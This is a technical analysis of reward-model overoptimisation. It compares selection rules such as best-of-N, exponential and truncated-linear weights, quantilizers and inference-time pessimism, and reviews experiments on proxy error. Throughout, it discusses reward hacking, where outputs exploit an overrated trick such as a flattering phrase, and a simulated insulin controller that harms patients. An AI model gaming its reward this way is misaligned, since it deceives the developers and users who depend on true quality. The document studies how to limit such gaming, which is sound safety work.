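Light tails alone don't make strong selection safe when errors depend on the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the true reward is standard Gaussian. Outputs with a true reward between −1 and 1 have a Gaussian error with mean 0 and variance 4, and all other outputs have no error. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. But a score of 10 is far more likely to come from a large error than from a true reward of 10, so nearly all high-scoring outputs have a true reward between −1 and 1.

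They give the limit of the average true reward as zero, but it is 1. Among the outputs with errors, one with a true reward of 1 needs a smaller error to pass the threshold than one with a true reward of 0. This advantage grows with the threshold, until nearly all high scorers have a true reward close to 1. The counterexample still works, because the average would have grown without limit if every output had the same error distribution, so removing errors from the best outputs made selection worse.

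If the error depends on the true reward, optimisation can also leave the true reward far below its starting point. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of true reward, but its tail is thickest where the true reward is lowest. As selection gets stronger, the expected true reward falls towards minus infinity.

To find out which case applies to real reward models, Kwa and colleagues examined a small model based on Pythia 1.4B and a larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly Gaussian, as did the small model's scores for random strings of tokens. The shape of the distribution of Starling's scores for random strings was ambiguous.

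A search for strings that Starling would overrate also turned up little to exploit. The highest-scoring one got 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that returned it 1% of the time would raise the expected proxy reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. If the scores were Gaussian, the same divergence would allow a gain of about five standard deviations.

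This is some evidence against heavy-tailed errors in those two models, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. It doesn't show that the models are safe to optimise. Gao and colleagues had already found overoptimisation in reward models, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is dependence between error and true reward.

### The argument from scores near the maximum

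Hsu and colleagues compare two kinds of weights at the same temperature λ. The exponential weights, exp(proxy reward / λ), are those of soft best-of-N with many samples. The linear weights, 1 + proxy reward / λ, come from a version of Huang and colleagues' pessimistic rule without its threshold. Hsu and colleagues put both into the reduced regret bound, which is a sampling term plus ε times the distortion, minus the proxy gain. They then approximate each quantity for very large and very small κ.

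| κ | Weights | Approximate distortion | Approximate gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Exponential | 1 + 1/(4λ²κ) | (1 − λ(1 − e^(−1/λ)))/κ |
| Large | Linear | 1 + 1/(4(λ + 1)²κ) | 1/(2κ(λ + 1)) |
| Small | Exponential | 1 + κ²/(2λ²) | κ²/λ + κ³/λ² |
| Small | Linear | 1 + κ²/(2λ²) | κ²/λ |

For large κ, the distortion of exponential weights seems to grow without bound as λ falls, while that of linear weights stays bounded. Hsu and colleagues conclude that heavy tails call for cautious, linear weights. For small κ, both rules have the same approximate distortion and exponential weights have a slightly higher gain, so Hsu and colleagues conclude that light tails favour aggressive selection. Their intuition is that high scorers are so rare when tails are light that a cautious rule would hardly ever return one.

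### Checking the approximations

We tested these conclusions by integrating the weights exactly over the assumed distribution of scores. The exact values below come from our own calculations, with λ = 0.1.

| κ | Weights | Distortion, formula | Distortion, exact | Gain, formula | Gain, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Exponential | 3.50 | 1.11 | 0.090 | 0.081 |
| 10 | Linear | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.045 | 0.039 |
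| 0.1 | Exponential | 1.50 | 3.02 | 0.200 | 0.140 |
| 0.1 | Linear | 1.50 | 1.09 | 0.100 | 0.036 |

At κ = 10, exponential weights have about twice the gain of linear weights and only slightly more distortion. If we ignore the sampling term, which is negligible here for N of 16 or more, the bound is lower for exponential weights than for linear weights whenever the RMS error ε is below 0.46. The approximate formulas put this break-even point at 0.018, so using them at an error of 0.1 would lead us to choose linear weights even though the bound is lower for exponential weights.

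A distortion of 3.5 is impossible here. At κ = 10 most outputs already score near the maximum, so exponential weights can't make any of them much more likely. The largest normalised weight is 1.32, and E[v²] can't exceed it, so the distortion is at most √1.32, or 1.15.

The formula fails because Hsu and colleagues expand the average of exp(−gap/λ) and keep only the terms that contain the first two moments of the gap, dropping the rest as negligible. The m-th moment is 1/(mκ + 1), so every moment shrinks at the same rate, 1/κ, as κ grows. At low temperature the dropped terms are much larger than the ones they keep. At κ = 10 and λ = 0.1, for example, the second-order term is 2.4 and the ninth has magnitude about 30. The formula for linear weights doesn't have this problem because it involves only two moments.

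Keeping all the terms of order 1/κ gives a different result for low temperatures:

distortion of exponential weights ≈ 1 + (ln(1/(2λ)) + 0.577)/(2κ)

The distortion grows with the logarithm of 1/λ instead of exploding. At κ = 10 and λ = 0.01, the original formula gives 251, the corrected one gives 1.22, and the exact value is 1.25.

At κ = 0.1, the results reverse. Exponential weights have the higher gain but nearly three times the distortion of linear weights, and their bound is lower only if ε is below 0.054. Part of the discrepancy arises because the small-κ formulas assume κ is much smaller than λ, and here the two are equal.

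The comparison is also incomplete when κ is very small. Hsu and colleagues include a third-order term in the gain of exponential weights but no third-order terms in the distortion. With all third-order terms included, exponential weights have 2κ³/λ² more gain than linear weights and 2κ³/λ³ more distortion. Since the distortion is multiplied by ε, exponential weights are better only if λ is greater than ε. An exact calculation at κ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1 puts the break-even error at 0.096, close to the predicted 0.1. The choice matters little there, because the two gains differ by only 0.0002.

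When κ is small, the sampling term further weakens the case for exponential weights. The approximation gives both rules the same term because it replaces exp(proxy reward / λ) with 1 + proxy reward / λ, even for the top score. At λ = 0.1, the top score's weight is 22,026 under the exponential rule and 11 under the linear one. Exact integration at κ = 0.1 gives a largest normalised weight of 5,084 for the exponential rule and 5.8 for the linear one. With 1,024 samples, the sampling term is therefore 1.6 for exponential weights and practically zero for linear weights. By this bound, linear weights do better even if the proxy is perfect.

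Without the sampling term, the break-even error at λ = 0.1 rises from 0.054 at κ = 0.1 to 0.23 at κ = 1 and 0.46 at κ = 10, which is the opposite of the claimed pattern. The tighter limit on the loss, which uses √(E[v²] − 1), gives 0.043, 0.17 and 0.15, so whether the break-even error is higher at κ = 1 or κ = 10 depends on the choice of bound. At λ = 1, exponential weights do better than linear ones for both κ = 0.1 and κ = 10 unless the error is close to the full range of the reward. All of these comparisons hold λ fixed, as Hsu and colleagues do, although exponential weights select more strongly than linear ones at the same λ.

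### The Best-of-Tails algorithm

Hsu and colleagues use their analysis to design Best-of-Tails, an algorithm that chooses between the two rules separately for each prompt. It uses a family of weights with a parameter α between 1 and 2:

w = (1 + (α − 1) · proxy reward / λ)^(1/(α − 1))

At α = 2 the weights are linear, and as α approaches 1 they become exponential. These weights come from maximising the proxy reward minus λ times a Tsallis divergence, which interpolates between the KL and chi-squared divergences. The exact solution contains a constant that the algorithm leaves out.

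The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw N outputs and rescale their proxy rewards to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Estimate κ from the top K scores, where K is about √N. The estimate is the average of ln((1 − s)/(1 − r)), where r runs over the top K scores and s is the next score down. Statisticians call this the Hill estimator.
3. Set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a reference value.
4. Pick one of the N outputs with probability proportional to its weight.

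Suppose N is 16 and the five highest scores are 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.90. The estimate of κ is 0.81. With κ₀ = 0.1, a value Hsu and colleagues use in one experiment, α is 1.89. If λ is 0.1, an output that scores 0.98 has 1.9 times the weight of one that scores 0.5. Exponential weights would make the ratio about 120.

The estimate is noisy for small N. Its standard error is roughly κ/√K, which is 50% of κ for N = 16 and 18% for N = 1,024. Hsu and colleagues warn that the noise may affect the choice of α when N is below 50, and that the estimate can also be wrong when the scores form several separate clusters.

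It also depends on the maximum score. Reward models usually have no fixed maximum, so a developer has to choose one. If the developer in the example had set the maximum twice as high, every rescaled score would be half as large. The estimate of κ would fall from 0.81 to 0.05, and α from 1.89 to 1.32, even though the answers would be the same.

In their main experiments, Hsu and colleagues set κ₀ to the median estimate across prompts, which offsets much of this effect. This choice also gives about half of the prompts an α above 1.5, whatever their scores look like, so "heavy" means heavier than the typical prompt in the dataset and no longer corresponds to a fixed shape.

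Their theoretical argument for the formula in step 3 is Proposition 4, which extends the earlier approximations to every α between 1 and 2. For large κ, it has the same faulty distortion term and approximates the gain with a formula accurate only near α = 2. That formula gives exponential weights no gain, although Proposition 2 gives them twice the gain of linear weights at λ = 0.1. The approximate gain therefore rises with α, whereas the actual gain falls. The errors in the distortion and the gain both make caution look better than it is.

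### What the scores don't reveal

Because best-of-N uses only ranks, κ affects its gain but not its distortion:

| N | Distortion | Gain, κ = 0.1 | Gain, κ = 1 | Gain, κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 0.092 | 0.300 | 0.090 |
| 16 | 2.87 | 0.191 | 0.441 | 0.091 |
| 256 | 11.3 | 0.363 | 0.496 | 0.091 |

This supports a limited form of caution. When κ is 10, the best of four outputs already scores almost as high as possible, so further draws add distortion but little gain. When κ is 0.1, further draws keep raising the proxy reward. A developer who uses best-of-N has a reason to stop earlier when scores cluster near the maximum, because little remains to gain, though the clustering doesn't imply that the errors are worse.

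A more basic problem is that κ describes the scores, while the harm depends on the errors. A perfect proxy with a uniform score has κ = 1, and so does the running example, where the top 1% of outputs are worthless. Best-of-Tails would on average set the same α for both, even though stronger selection always helps with the perfect proxy and best-of-N does harm beyond N = 10 in the running example. A developer can also change κ without changing the ranking. For example, replacing each score r with 1 − (1 − r)^10 multiplies κ by ten.

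Best-of-Tails could still be a good algorithm if the shape of the scores happens to predict where the proxy is wrong. Many scores near the maximum might mean that the model has found a trick that the scorer overrates. They might equally mean that the prompt is easy and most answers are good, in which case strong selection is unnecessary but harmless. Finding out which explanation is more common for a given model and scorer requires true rewards.

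The experiments by Hsu and colleagues compare the true reward each rule achieves, and Best-of-Tails often does well. But an intermediate α might do well on average even if κ contained no information about errors. To test this, a developer could shuffle the estimated values of κ among the prompts and rerun the algorithm. If the true reward stayed the same, the benefit would come from intermediate weights rather than from adapting to the tail. The developer could also group prompts by their estimated κ and measure how fast the average error rises near the top of the ranking in each group.

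## Which selection rules give the most gain for a given distortion?

Exponential weights, linear weights and best-of-N's weights, N·u^(N−1), can all reach a higher proxy gain by selecting harder, so a fair comparison has to hold the distortion equal. Among all weights that average 1 and have a given E[v²], which ones raise the expected proxy reward the most?

### Deriving the efficient weights

Imagine moving a little probability from one output to another. The expected proxy reward changes in proportion to the difference between their scores, and E[v²] changes in proportion to the difference between their weights. If the weights are already the best possible for their E[v²], no combination of such moves can raise the gain without also raising E[v²]. This is true only if the score is a linear function of the weight, τ + βv, across all outputs with positive weight. Outputs that score below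 τ would need a negative weight, so they get zero:

v = max(0, proxy reward − τ) / β

This is the *truncated-linear rule*. The chosen E[v²] and the requirement that v averages 1 determine the threshold τ and the scale β. When the distortion budget is small, τ lies below the lowest score and the rule excludes nothing. As the budget grows, τ moves up through the ranking.

For a score that is uniform on [0,1], let s = 1 − τ be the share of outputs above the threshold. The weight rises from 0 at the threshold to 2/s at the top, and

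E[v²] = 4/(3s)

proxy gain = 1/2 − s/3

At s = 1 the weight is 2u, which is also the weight of best-of-2. On a uniform score, best-of-2 is therefore exactly efficient.

The same argument works for other measures of distortion. With a fixed KL divergence, the score has to be linear in ln v instead of v, so the weights are exponential in the score. With a cap M on the largest weight, the best rule gives weight M to the top-ranked outputs until their total probability reaches 1, which is the same as drawing uniformly from the top 1/M of the ranking.

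Each measure of distortion bounds the loss under a different assumption about the proxy's errors, so the selection rule that gives the most gain for a given distortion depends on what we know about those errors.

| What we know about the errors | What we hold fixed | Efficient weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | Largest weight | Equal for the top fraction, zero below |
| RMS error | E[v²] | Proportional to the excess over a threshold |
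| Fourth moment | E[v^(4/3)] | Proportional to the cube of that excess |
| Sub-Gaussian | KL divergence | Exponential in the score |

Best-of-4 on a uniformly distributed score u weights each candidate by 4u³, which is proportional to the cube of the score's excess over a threshold of zero. It is therefore efficient for someone who knows the fourth moment of the error.

### Shape against strength

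The next table compares the proxy gains of four rules on a uniform score. In each column, we set the strength of the other three rules so that they match best-of-8 on one measure of distortion.

| Rule | Same E[v²] (4.27) | Same KL divergence (1.20) | Same largest weight (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated-linear | 0.396 | 0.379 | 0.417 |
| Exponential | 0.383 | 0.390 | 0.375 |
| Uniform draw from the top | 0.383 | 0.350 | 0.438 |
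| Best-of-8 | 0.389 | 0.389 | 0.389 |

Each column has a different best rule, as the derivation predicts. At equal E[v²], the best and worst rules differ in gain by 0.013. Going from best-of-4 to best-of-8 increases the gain by 0.089, about seven times as much. The differences between rules shrink further when selection is strong. The truncated-linear rule falls short of the maximum gain of 0.5 by 4/(9·E[v²]), and the other three fall short by about 1/(2·E[v²]).

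The strength of selection also matters more than the shape of the rule for the guaranteed true gain. If we know only that the error has a standard deviation of 0.1, best-of-N can guarantee at most 0.209, at N = 7. The truncated-linear rule can guarantee 0.216, and a uniform draw from the top can guarantee 0.202. Switching from the truncated-linear rule to best-of-7 lowers the guarantee by 0.007, while increasing N from 7 to 48 eliminates it.

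No rule can guarantee a gain of more than 0.216. This follows from the arrangement of errors that is worst for the truncated-linear rule at its best strength, where the threshold is 0.66. In that arrangement, the errors grow with the score just fast enough that every output above the threshold has the same true reward, 0.716, and no output below it has a higher one. The average true reward under the reference policy is 0.5, so no re-weighting can gain more than 0.216 on this problem.

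### Quantilizers

In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), coined the term *q-quantilizer* for a rule that draws uniformly from the top fraction q of a reference distribution, ranked by expected utility. She intended it for future AI agents, with actions a human might plausibly take as the reference distribution. According to MIRI's summary, *New paper* (2015), an agent using this rule would be a compromise between a human and a maximiser. It could find better strategies than a typical person, but would rarely choose a bizarre one.

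Taylor's main result is that the expected cost of relying on a q-quantilizer is at most 1/q times that of relying on the reference distribution, which is 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. This holds for any cost that is never negative, even one that nobody has thought of, because no weight exceeds 1/q and so E[v · cost] can't exceed E[cost]/q.

MIRI adds that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this guarantee. A rule that satisfies the bound for every possible cost must satisfy it when the cost falls on a single output, so it can't give any output a weight above 1/q. The most useful rule under that cap gives the best outputs the full weight of 1/q.

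In our running example, where the top 1% of outputs by proxy reward are worthless, a quantilizer has an expected true reward of

1 − q/2 − 0.00995/q

where 0.00995 is the average error under the reference policy. The maximum is 0.859, at q = 0.14, compared with 0.814 for best-of-N at its best N. The following values are for each rule at its best strength.

| Rule | True reward | Weight of the top-scoring output |
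|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.14 | 0.859 | 7.1 |
| Truncated-linear, threshold 0.76 | 0.839 | 8.4 |
| Best-of-9 | 0.814 | 9.0 |
| Exponential, temperature 0.095 | 0.806 | 10.6 |

The shape of the selection rule does matter here. The quantilizer does best because it gives the worthless outputs no more weight than the good ones with slightly lower proxy scores. It beats best-of-N with the best choice of N for any q between 0.065 and 0.30, so q doesn't need to be set precisely.

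The ranking holds beyond this example. Any rule whose weight never falls as the score rises, including best-of-N, is equivalent to drawing q at random and applying the quantilizer with that q. Its expected true reward is an average of the quantilizers' expected true rewards, so it can't exceed that of the best one. Whatever the proxy's errors, some quantilizer therefore does at least as well as best-of-N, the truncated-linear rule or exponential weights at any strength.

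The right q is hard to find without true rewards. For a uniform score, the truncated-linear rule is equivalent to drawing q at random between 0 and s, with larger values more likely. Varying q hedges against not knowing where the errors are, so the rule has a better guarantee based on the error's standard deviation than any single quantilizer.

Other knowledge can favour a single q. Suppose a developer knows only that the proxy never underrates an output and overrates outputs by m on average. The true reward of a quantilizer on a uniform score is then at least 1 − q/2 − m/q, and this lower limit is highest at q = √(2m). In the running example m is 0.00995, so the developer would choose q = 0.14, which is the best possible value. All of the error in that example lies inside the top 14%, so the average error among the selected outputs is exactly m/q, the most it can be.

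Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, compares quantilizing with its two extremes, imitating the reference policy (q = 1) and optimising fully (q close to zero). The cost bound grows as 1/q, so full optimisation is worthwhile only if the benefit grows faster than 1/q, a case Carey considers too pathological to worry about. Imitation is often best, because a smaller q may raise the cost more than the benefit. Quantilizing is best if some actions are both fairly common and much better than average.

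LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. With a language model and a reward model, however, it is simple to run a rough version that draws N outputs and returns a random one of the k with the highest proxy reward. In the running example, picking from the top 3 of 20 gives a true reward of 0.838. This takes more computation than best-of-N, which needs only 9 draws to reach its peak.

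The cost bound is of little use if ordinary behaviour already has a high expected cost. MIRI mentions scenarios in which ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. In these scenarios, the reference policy's large expected costs may be offset by equally large benefits, but a 0.1-quantilizer could multiply the costs by 10 without increasing the benefits as much.

Quantilizers also perform poorly in repeated games. If a 0.1-quantilizer makes three separate decisions, some sequences of actions become 1,000 times as likely, and so could a harm that depends on the whole sequence. The limit stays at a factor of 10 only if the total harm is the sum of separate harms from each decision.

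### Inference-time pessimism

Huang and colleagues designed a selection rule, which they call *inference-time pessimism*, that comes close to truncated-linear weights for any proxy. It starts from a training objective in which a penalty on chi-squared divergence counteracts the proxy reward. They halve the divergence, so in our notation the objective is

E[v · proxy reward] − (β/2)·(E[v²] − 1)

The optimal weights are max(0, proxy reward − τ)/β, with τ chosen so that they average 1. A larger β lowers the threshold and keeps the rule closer to the reference policy. The algorithm produces approximately this distribution without training anything:

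1. Draw N outputs from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the τ for which the weights of these outputs average 1.
3. Draw a new batch of outputs and go through them in order. Accept each one with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, M = (R − τ)/β, where R is the maximum score.
4. Return the first accepted output. If N outputs in a row fail, return one more random draw.

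To find τ, the algorithm sorts the scores and first assumes that every output scores above the threshold. Suppose β is 0.1 and the scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If all five outputs had positive weights, τ would be the average score minus β, or 0.5. But 0.2 is below 0.5, so the algorithm drops that output and solves for τ again. It repeats this until only the top two outputs remain, with τ = 0.65 and weights of 1.5 and 3.5. The weights then average 1 over the original five outputs.

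The β in the weights cancels the β in M, so the acceptance probability is (proxy reward − τ)/(R − τ). In the example, the rule always accepts an output that scores 1 and accepts one that scores 0.8 in 43% of cases. To reduce sampling in their experiments, Huang and colleagues use the same samples for steps 2 and 3, and they fall back on best-of-N if the rule accepts none of them.

A short argument explains the guarantee. Let v be the ideal weights and v* those of the comparison policy, with E[v*²] = C. Since v maximises the objective,

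E[v* · proxy reward] − E[v · proxy reward] ≤ (β/2)·(C − E[v²])

Replacing proxy rewards with true rewards adds at most ε√C for the errors under v* and ε√E[v²] for those under v. Adding everything up gives

regret ≤ ε√C + βC/2 + (ε√E[v²] − (β/2)·E[v²])

The bracket contains the rule's own distortion cost and the penalty on it. For small E[v²] the cost is larger, but it grows only with the square root of E[v²], so the penalty catches up. The bracket can never exceed ε²/(2β), and therefore

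regret ≤ ε√C + βC/2 + ε²/(2β)

The right-hand side is smallest at β = ε/√C, where it equals 2ε√C. No selection rule can guarantee regret below order ε√C, so this is optimal up to a constant factor. Huang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the finite-sample algorithm. Their result requires N to be at least of order R√C/ε, ignoring logarithms, which is more than best-of-N needs for its weaker guarantee.

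For C = 10 and ε = 0.1, the ideal weights have a regret of at most 0.63. The best-of-N bounds for the same C and ε are all above 1, which is the entire range of the reward. In the running example, the recommended β is 0.032, which puts the threshold at 0.75 and gives a true reward of 0.839. The actual regret is 0.10, compared with 0.18 for best-of-22, the N that minimises the best-of-N bound.

Extra samples don't worsen this guarantee because β, not N, limits the weights. In the running example, the largest weight is about 8 however many outputs the algorithm draws. More draws only make the estimate of τ more accurate and reduce the chance that the algorithm rejects every output. The true reward therefore settles near 0.839, whereas under best-of-N it falls towards zero.

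The guarantee is a lower bound on performance, so it doesn't imply that every increase in N helps. Huang and colleagues point out that if the rule does better than the bound with few samples, its performance may decline as N grows, though not below the bound.

The best β depends on C and ε, and a developer may know neither. But the bound is fairly insensitive to errors in β. Setting β too high or too low by a factor of two raises the bound from 2ε√C to 2.25ε√C, and a factor of ten roughly triples it.

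Exponential weights can also fail to reach this limit whatever the value of β, because a KL penalty doesn't control E[v²]. Huang and colleagues add that rejection sampling from exponential weights may require exp(R/β) samples, or about 22,000 for R = 1 and β = 0.1. It takes that many when nearly all outputs score close to zero. If scores are uniformly distributed, the largest normalised weight for the same R and β is 10, so rejection sampling would accept one output in ten.

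### What the missing threshold changes

When Hsu and colleagues compare pessimistic with exponential selection, they omit the threshold τ from the pessimistic weights. In one place they make the weights proportional to proxy reward / λ. Normalising cancels λ, so it has no effect, although it should control the strength of selection. Elsewhere they use 1 + proxy reward / λ, which is equivalent to fixing the threshold at −λ. Since λ is positive, this threshold is always negative, so every output with a positive proxy reward keeps a positive weight.

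This severely limits how hard the rule can select. On a uniform score, its most concentrated weights are 2u, the same as for best-of-2, so its proxy gain can't exceed 0.167 and its E[v²] can't exceed 1.33. In the running example, its true reward is at most 0.647, compared with 0.839 for truncated-linear weights.

Hsu and colleagues therefore compare a rule that can select as strongly as we like with one that can barely select at all. Part of the difference they attribute to pessimism comes from the missing threshold. Huang and colleagues' own rule can select as strongly as exponential weights if β is small enough.

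### Rules that use more than the score

All the rules so far use only the proxy reward, so they can't distinguish a good output from an overrated one with the same score. Two further approaches also use other information.

*MBR-BoN*, from work by Jinnai and others, scores each candidate by its proxy reward plus a constant times its average similarity to the other samples, and returns the candidate with the highest total. The developer chooses the constant. MBR stands for minimum Bayes risk, an older method that picks the output most like the rest. If the constant is 0.2, a candidate with a reward of 0.95 and an average similarity of 0.2 totals 0.99, while one with a reward of 0.90 and a similarity of 0.6 totals 1.02, so the rule picks the second, more typical answer.

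Hsu and colleagues describe this as regularisation with a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If a policy always returns the same output, the distance is the average dissimilarity between that output and random draws from the reference policy. Unlike the chi-squared and KL divergences, it depends on the content of the outputs. Moving probability to a rare answer adds little to the distance if the answer is a paraphrase of a common one.

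Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty for unfamiliar outputs. They take the reward model's internal representation of an answer at an intermediate layer and train a second, smaller network to predict it. The training data are ordinary answers from the reference policy, without any labels. On similar answers the predictions should be accurate, and on unusual ones they should be poor. The adjusted score is

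proxy reward − λ · (squared prediction error)

and the rule returns the candidate with the highest adjusted score. The idea reverses a method from reinforcement learning, where a "curious" agent earns extra reward for visiting situations it predicts badly. The penalty costs about as much to compute as the reward itself.

The approach differs from Huang and colleagues' rule in what it tries to reduce. It is still best-of-N with a new ranking, so without ties E[v²] is N²/(2N − 1) as before. Any benefit comes from the adjusted score's errors being less harmful. Yu and colleagues criticise inference-time pessimism, which Block also helped develop, as too conservative because it discourages departures from the reference policy whether or not they come from flaws in the reward model. Their approach is more selective, but it depends on unfamiliarity being a good guide to error.

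Yu and colleagues support the penalty with a theorem for a simplified setting with linear rewards. There, the adjusted rule beats ordinary best-of-N by at least the order of √(ln N) in true reward. It also falls short of the truly best of the N samples by an amount that becomes negligible relative to that sample's reward. They acknowledge that their assumptions, which include conditions on both networks, are fairly strong.

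Neither approach is certain to help in the running example. If the trick is a flattering phrase in an otherwise normal answer, it hardly changes the answer's similarity to other samples. The faulty answers also make up 1% of the reference policy's output, so 10,000 training answers for a predictor would include about 100 faulty ones, and the predictor might learn to predict them well. Both methods are better suited to faults that are very rare or make an answer look strange, and they may also penalise excellent answers that are unusual.

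### Training towards the same weights

Training with a penalty has the same optimal weights as selection if the model answers each prompt once and can represent any distribution over answers. The optimal weights are exponential under the KL penalty used in RLHF and truncated-linear under a chi-squared penalty. Huang and colleagues report that χPO, an earlier training method that several of them developed, can also achieve regret of order ε√C. χPO uses chi-squared regularisation when learning from a fixed set of preference data, and inference-time pessimism applies the same idea to selection.

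The objective in *Correlated Proxies* penalises √χ² instead of χ². This changes the strength of the optimal weighting but not its shape, because the truncated-linear rule still gives the most proxy reward for any given χ². In the running example, the correlation ρ is 0.94, which gives a penalty coefficient of 0.098, an optimal threshold of 0.66 and a true reward of 0.83. Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation-based bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.23 for these weights, and the actual gain is 0.34.

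*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* turns the same assumption into a game. The policy maximises its expected reward while an adversary picks the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. This worst reward has an explicit formula, and substituting it turns the policy's objective into the lower bound that was exact for best-of-2:

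ρG − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − G²)

where G is again the proxy gain in standard deviations. The objective differs from that of Laidlaw and colleagues in two ways. Relative to the proxy gain, the penalty's coefficient is √(1 − ρ²)/ρ instead of √(1 − ρ²), so it becomes much larger when the correlation is weak. The penalty also excludes G², the linear part of the divergence.

For a single answer to a prompt, the optimum is again truncated-linear, because a higher G at the same χ² improves both terms. The rule is only slightly more conservative in the running example, where the threshold falls from 0.66 to 0.60. The guaranteed gain rises to 0.26, while the true reward drops from 0.83 to 0.82.

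A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance between cars. This leaves the adversary fewer reward functions to choose from. It also makes the worst one easier to interpret, because its feature weights show which mistakes in the proxy would hurt the policy most.

### What training adds

If the reference policy writes an excellent answer once in a billion attempts, best-of-1,000 will almost never find it. Training can make such an answer common in stages, because each update changes the distribution from which the next samples come. For the same reason, training can also make an equally rare but overrated answer common. Best-of-N can multiply an answer's probability by at most N, but training has no such built-in limit, so the penalty has to provide one.

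Training also moves computation from answering prompts to the training run. A selection rule draws N answers for every prompt, while a trained model draws one. Some methods combine the two by training a model to imitate the output distribution of best-of-N, as Hsu and colleagues describe. But selection lets a developer change β, q or N for each prompt without retraining. Its weights also follow a known formula, whereas a trained model only approximates the weights that its objective specifies.

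The largest difference appears when a system takes many actions in a row, since each action affects which situations come next. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated controller that gives insulin to patients with diabetes. The proxy overweights the cost of insulin, so the trained controller gives slightly less at a typical step than the reference policy does. Despite this small change, the patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range.

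A penalty on each action separately can miss how large E[v²] becomes over a whole sequence. If each of 100 independent steps has an E[v²] of 1.1, the sequence has an E[v²] of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement in true reward. Their own penalty avoids the problem because it compares how often each policy visits a situation and takes a given action there. They expect this difference to matter for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

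These visit frequencies have no simple formula, so the training method has to estimate them. Laidlaw and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish the new policy's situations and actions from those of the reference policy. The algorithm estimates the weight v from the classifier's output and subtracts an amount proportional to v from the proxy reward at each step. A situation that has become 1,000 times as common therefore gets 1,000 times the penalty of one whose frequency hasn't changed. If the classifier underestimates v in a situation that the reference policy almost never reaches, the penalty there will be too small.

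## What have experiments found?

Gao and colleagues set the pattern for later experiments in 2022. Human judgments of every output would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by that model. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and fitted the rise in true reward as a function of d = √KL:

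best-of-N: true gain = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: true gain = d · (α − β·ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy. Larger proxies gave higher peaks. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to N = 60,000.

Under the first formula, the true reward returns to its starting value at four times the KL divergence of the peak. If the reward peaks at N = 10, it returns to its starting value at about N = 740. In the running example, where the top 1% of outputs are worthless, this happens at N = 69. The formula's harmful term, β·d², is proportional to the KL divergence rather than to the distortion √E[v²], so the losses in this experiment grew much more slowly than the worst-case limit allows.

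Later experiments reproduced the rise and fall with other models, and several replaced the synthetic true reward with answers that a program can check. In these experiments, best-of-N still worked well at thousands of samples with some reward models.

### Weak and strong reward models

Huang and colleagues compared best-of-N with their pessimistic rule, which approximates truncated-linear weights. They tested both on GSM8K, about 200 college-level questions in mathematics and chemistry from the MMLU benchmark, and 512 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. For each question, a language model wrote about 20,000 answers, and the researchers repeatedly drew samples of 8,192 from them. The true reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

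The following results are for Phi-3-Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, on GSM8K. They are changes relative to the model's accuracy without selection, so a change of −5.6% would lower an accuracy of 80% to 75.5%.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
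| ArmoRM | 8 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-N did worse than no selection. With the two strongest, it did about as well as the pessimistic rule or slightly better. The standard errors are about one percentage point, so the differences in the last two rows could be due to chance.

Huang and colleagues report such results for 11 combinations of language model and test. The next table counts them for each reward model. The last column is the average change in accuracy under the pessimistic rule minus the average change under best-of-N.

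| Reward model | Best-of-N worse than no selection | Pessimistic rule better than best-of-N | Average advantage of the pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 9 of 11 | 10 of 11 | +7.1 |
| Gemma-RM | 0 of 11 | 10 of 11 | +2.3 |
| Llama-RM | 0 of 11 | 4 of 11 | −0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 0 of 11 | 4 of 11 | −1.3 |

Most of the benefit of pessimism comes from one weak reward model, OASST. The largest difference is for Mistral-7B on MATH, where selection with OASST cut accuracy by 20% under best-of-N and raised it by 10% under the pessimistic rule. With ArmoRM, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose more under best-of-N than under the pessimistic rule on both MATH (102% against 91%) and GSM8K (64% against 53%).

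Huang and colleagues' comparison favours the pessimistic rule, because they report its results at the best penalty β but fix N at 8,192 for best-of-N. The two methods perform similarly when N is also tuned. Huang and colleagues expected this, because best-of-N is close to optimal on tasks with right and wrong answers. Testing their main theoretical claim would need a finer measure of quality, such as whether each step of a proof is correct.

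The cases where the pessimistic rule did clearly worse are harder to explain by theory. With a small enough β, the rule concentrates on the top-scoring sample and becomes best-of-N, so at its best β it should at least match best-of-8,192. It fell about 10 percentage points short for Mistral-7B with ArmoRM, which suggests that the experiment didn't include small enough values of β.

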